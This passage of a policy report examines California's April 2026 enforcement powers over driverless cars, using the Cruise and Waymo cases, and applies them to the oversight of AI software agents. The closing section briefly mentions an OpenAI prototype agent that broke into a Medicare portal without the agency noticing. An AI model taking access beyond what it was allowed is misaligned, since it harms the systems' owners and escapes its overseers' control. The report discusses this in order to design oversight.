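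The company must therefore also submit a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The law firm Covington notes that the DMV will examine the substance of these documents and may bring in outside experts. It adds that the DMV must be satisfied that a car poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define.

A permit covers only certain conditions, such as types of road, areas and hours. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to certify that its cars are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside those conditions. To add a new type of road or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, the company must apply again, update its safety case and, for an ordinary car, drive another 25,000 test miles.

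### A pyramid with middle levels

Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. That left the wide gap between warnings and suspension that Scott calls a broken pyramid. The April rules fill much of this gap. The DMV now has these powers over deployed cars, listed from the bottom row up:

| Level | What happens | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | The company loses its permit | Largely the same as for suspension |
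| Suspension | The company must take the affected cars off the road until it has dealt with the problem | An unreasonable risk, normally after 30 days' notice; an imminent hazard or false safety information, at once |
| Restriction | The DMV limits fleet size, place, type of road, hours, speed or weather, or requires a person in the car | A problem that doesn't call for full suspension; an imminent hazard, at once |
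| Demand for information | The company must explain incidents and hand over evidence such as video | A suspected violation, or a credible report from officials or the public |
| Notice of noncompliance | The company must send the DMV a police officer's notice within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority | An officer sees an apparent traffic violation |
| Routine reports | The company reports crashes, and gives quarterly figures for miles driven and cars that got stuck | None needed |

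The DMV can skip levels. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can impose a restriction immediately. The company then has five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. This partly answers the objection that escalation is too slow for serious risks.

The notices, which police could issue from 1 July, are the weakest level. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car with the insurance papers, and the DMV depends on the company to pass it on. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, adds that the notices carry no set penalty and that it is unclear what the DMV will do with them. A human driver, by contrast, would pay a fine and could eventually lose their licence. Still,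 a hundred notices about the same junction would give the DMV information that a crash report might not.

The new reports should also help, because before April the DMV learned about stuck cars only from social media and the news. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and on one call they waited on hold for 53 minutes.

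Companies must now answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also declare a temporary exclusion zone, for example around a fire, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. These zones respond to an emergency rather than to anything the company did wrong, so they aren't a level of the pyramid. They give people outside the company a quick way to limit its cars, which no outsider has for a refund agent.

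### Cruise's suspension in 2023

The DMV had used its old powers against only two companies. One was Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. The company lost its driverless permit, although federal investigators traced the crash to rare rounding errors and accepted its repair of the three affected cars.

The other was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In August 2023, days after another state regulator let Cruise expand its service, its cars blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV thought these problems did not justify taking every car off the road, but it had no power to order anything less. It therefore persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

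On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October (Hawkins, 2023, *California DMV suspends Cruise's robotaxi permit 'effective immediately'*). Cruise had allegedly paused a video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging. The company never regained permission to operate without a driver, and General Motors later closed the taxi service.

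Cruise probably would not have survived under the new rules either. Giving false safety information is still a ground for immediate suspension, and a regulator that has to rely on a company's evidence can hardly overlook it. The new powers would have made more difference in August, when they would have let the DMV order a smaller fleet, or keep the cars off the streets where they caused the most trouble, without Cruise's agreement.

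### Waymo's freeway restriction in 2026

Waymo had driven on California's freeways for years before it began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past ramp closure signs and into freeway work zones. These incidents happened in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May, recalled 3,871 cars for a software update in June, and returned to freeways in late July.

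On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

The DMV's restriction took effect on 11 November, six days after the first of these incidents, but the public did not learn of it until 17 November. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo may not operate or test driverless cars on any freeway in the state but can continue its service on other streets. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the November incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after similar incidents on 18 May (*‘Hazard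 to Public Safety’*).

Waymo then paused its freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin as Waymo's freeway areas outside California. The cars presumably run much the same software in every city, so a fault found near San Francisco was a reason for caution elsewhere.

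Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that cars entered closed lanes 11 times and that Waymo had no final fix. At the end of November the cars were still off the freeways, and the DMV had given no date for their return.

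Before its driverless cars can return to freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they may meet. In July, the company went back to freeways after saying it had updated the software, but this time it has to satisfy the DMV first. The announced conditions don't include a pass mark. To be 95 percent confident that the cars would wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, the DMV would need to see them handle about 3,000 closures without an error. Waymo can collect some of this evidence now because it still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

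The sequence resembles responsive regulation because the DMV gave Waymo a chance to correct the fault and imposed a restriction when it recurred. The drawback was that almost six months passed between the May incidents and the order, and for more than three of those months the cars carried passengers on freeways with a fault that the update had not fixed. If the DMV had demanded the same proof in July, the November incidents might not have happened.

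### A good safety record and an imminent hazard

Waymo can fairly cite its overall record. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that Waymo published an analysis in September in which its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, puts the difference at 841 crashes over 271 million driverless miles. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance.

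This is the company's own analysis, but the IIHS study found much the same pattern. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports a gap of 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent in San Francisco.

Differences between types of road could be even larger without changing the average. Suppose 10 million of the 271 million miles were on freeways, and 80 of the 185 injury crashes happened there. The freeway rate would be 8 per million miles, about twice the average for human drivers in Waymo's comparison, yet the overall reduction would still be 82 percent. Nothing suggests that Waymo's freeway record is this bad, but the overall figure can't rule it out.

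Crash figures also leave out near misses. Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that its cars hit nothing. But if a car had a one in 50 chance of hitting a worker each time it entered a work zone, there would still be about an 80 percent chance that nobody was hit in 11 entries, so a clean record would be weak evidence of safety. The cars may therefore be much safer than human drivers on the whole and still put road workers in unacceptable danger.

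The restriction does fairly well on the three questions of the proportionality test. It is suitable because a driverless car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane. It was probably necessary, since Waymo's pause, recall and software update had not solved the problem. A restriction limited to the Bay Area would have been milder, but the earlier incidents in Phoenix suggest that the fault was not local. A ban only during crews' usual working hours might have been milder still, but it would not have covered the incident on Interstate 280 if that happened outside those hours.

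The net effect on safety depends on what replaces the lost trips. Waymo's figures imply that if the DMV had suspended the whole service, there would have been about three more injury crashes for every million miles that human drivers took over. A freeway ban avoids most of that harm, but it makes some journeys longer, and some passengers will presumably drive themselves instead.

The freeway ban fits the second recall less well, because police also direct traffic by hand on city streets, where the cars are still running. The rules allow the DMV to suspend cars immediately while their driving software is under an open federal recall, and the November recalls cover the entire fleet. The DMV therefore seems to have the power to stop every Waymo car in California, but it doesn't have to do so. Whether the freeway ban is enough depends on how well Waymo has dealt with hand signals in the meantime.

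### What software agents lack

The DMV could act with such precision because Waymo needed a licence, its fleet was known, people could see what the cars did, and freeway driving could be separated from the rest of the service. The retailer's refund agent and the OpenAI prototype that broke into the Medicare portal meet fewer of these four conditions.

| Condition | Waymo's cars | The refund agent | OpenAI's prototype |
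|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Need a permit to drive themselves | Needs none | Needed none |
| Known fleet | 4,488 cars with number plates | The retailer can count its copies, but no regulator has a list | Outsiders did not know it was running |
| Observable conduct | Police, road workers and other drivers can see it | Each customer sees one claim | The agency noticed nothing until OpenAI told it |
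| Separable uses | The DMV can remove freeways alone | The retailer can block payments or rejections alone | The ability to run commands serves ordinary research and break-ins alike |

The licence matters most because it lets the regulator act quickly. Waymo may drive in California only on the DMV's terms, so the DMV did not have to wait for an injury or win a court case. A consumer regulator usually has to show that a retailer broke the law before acting. For agents that do business with others, a public register like the one Hadfield proposes could partly replace a licence, especially if the state could limit an agent's registration to certain tasks instead of revoking it.

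A register could also list the fleet. Since a retailer can double the number of its agents in a minute, it would make more sense to register each version of an agent and the firms that use it than to register every copy.

Logs could make an agent's conduct observable after the event. Driverless cars also keep logs. A recorder must store the sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep it for three years. But people noticed the car in a closed lane on Interstate 280 without a log, because the police were already there and a passing driver filmed it. Passers-by don't see what an agent does, so somebody has to search its log.

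To make an agent's uses separable, the developer has to give it a distinct tool for each kind of action, so that the operator can remove one and leave the others. Registration and logging would not provide this separation. Separate tools are easy to design for a refund agent but much harder for a general agent that works by writing and running its own code, because the same access lets it draw a chart or attack a server. A regulator could still limit which systems such an agent can reach, which is the nearest equivalent to keeping a car off the freeway.

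The DMV also had an advantage because Waymo both develops its driving software and runs the taxis, so one order reached the company that could restrict the cars and repair them. In the refund agent's case, one firm can restrict the agent and a different firm can repair it.

Suppose the model that 20,000 shops share begins to reject valid claims for cracked goods. To copy the DMV, a regulator would need a register of the shops that use the model, logs of the mistaken rejections, and a permission to reject claims that is separate from the permission to pay refunds. It would also need the legal power to order the developer to switch off the permission to reject claims everywhere. The shops' agents could then keep paying refunds while clerks handled the rejections.
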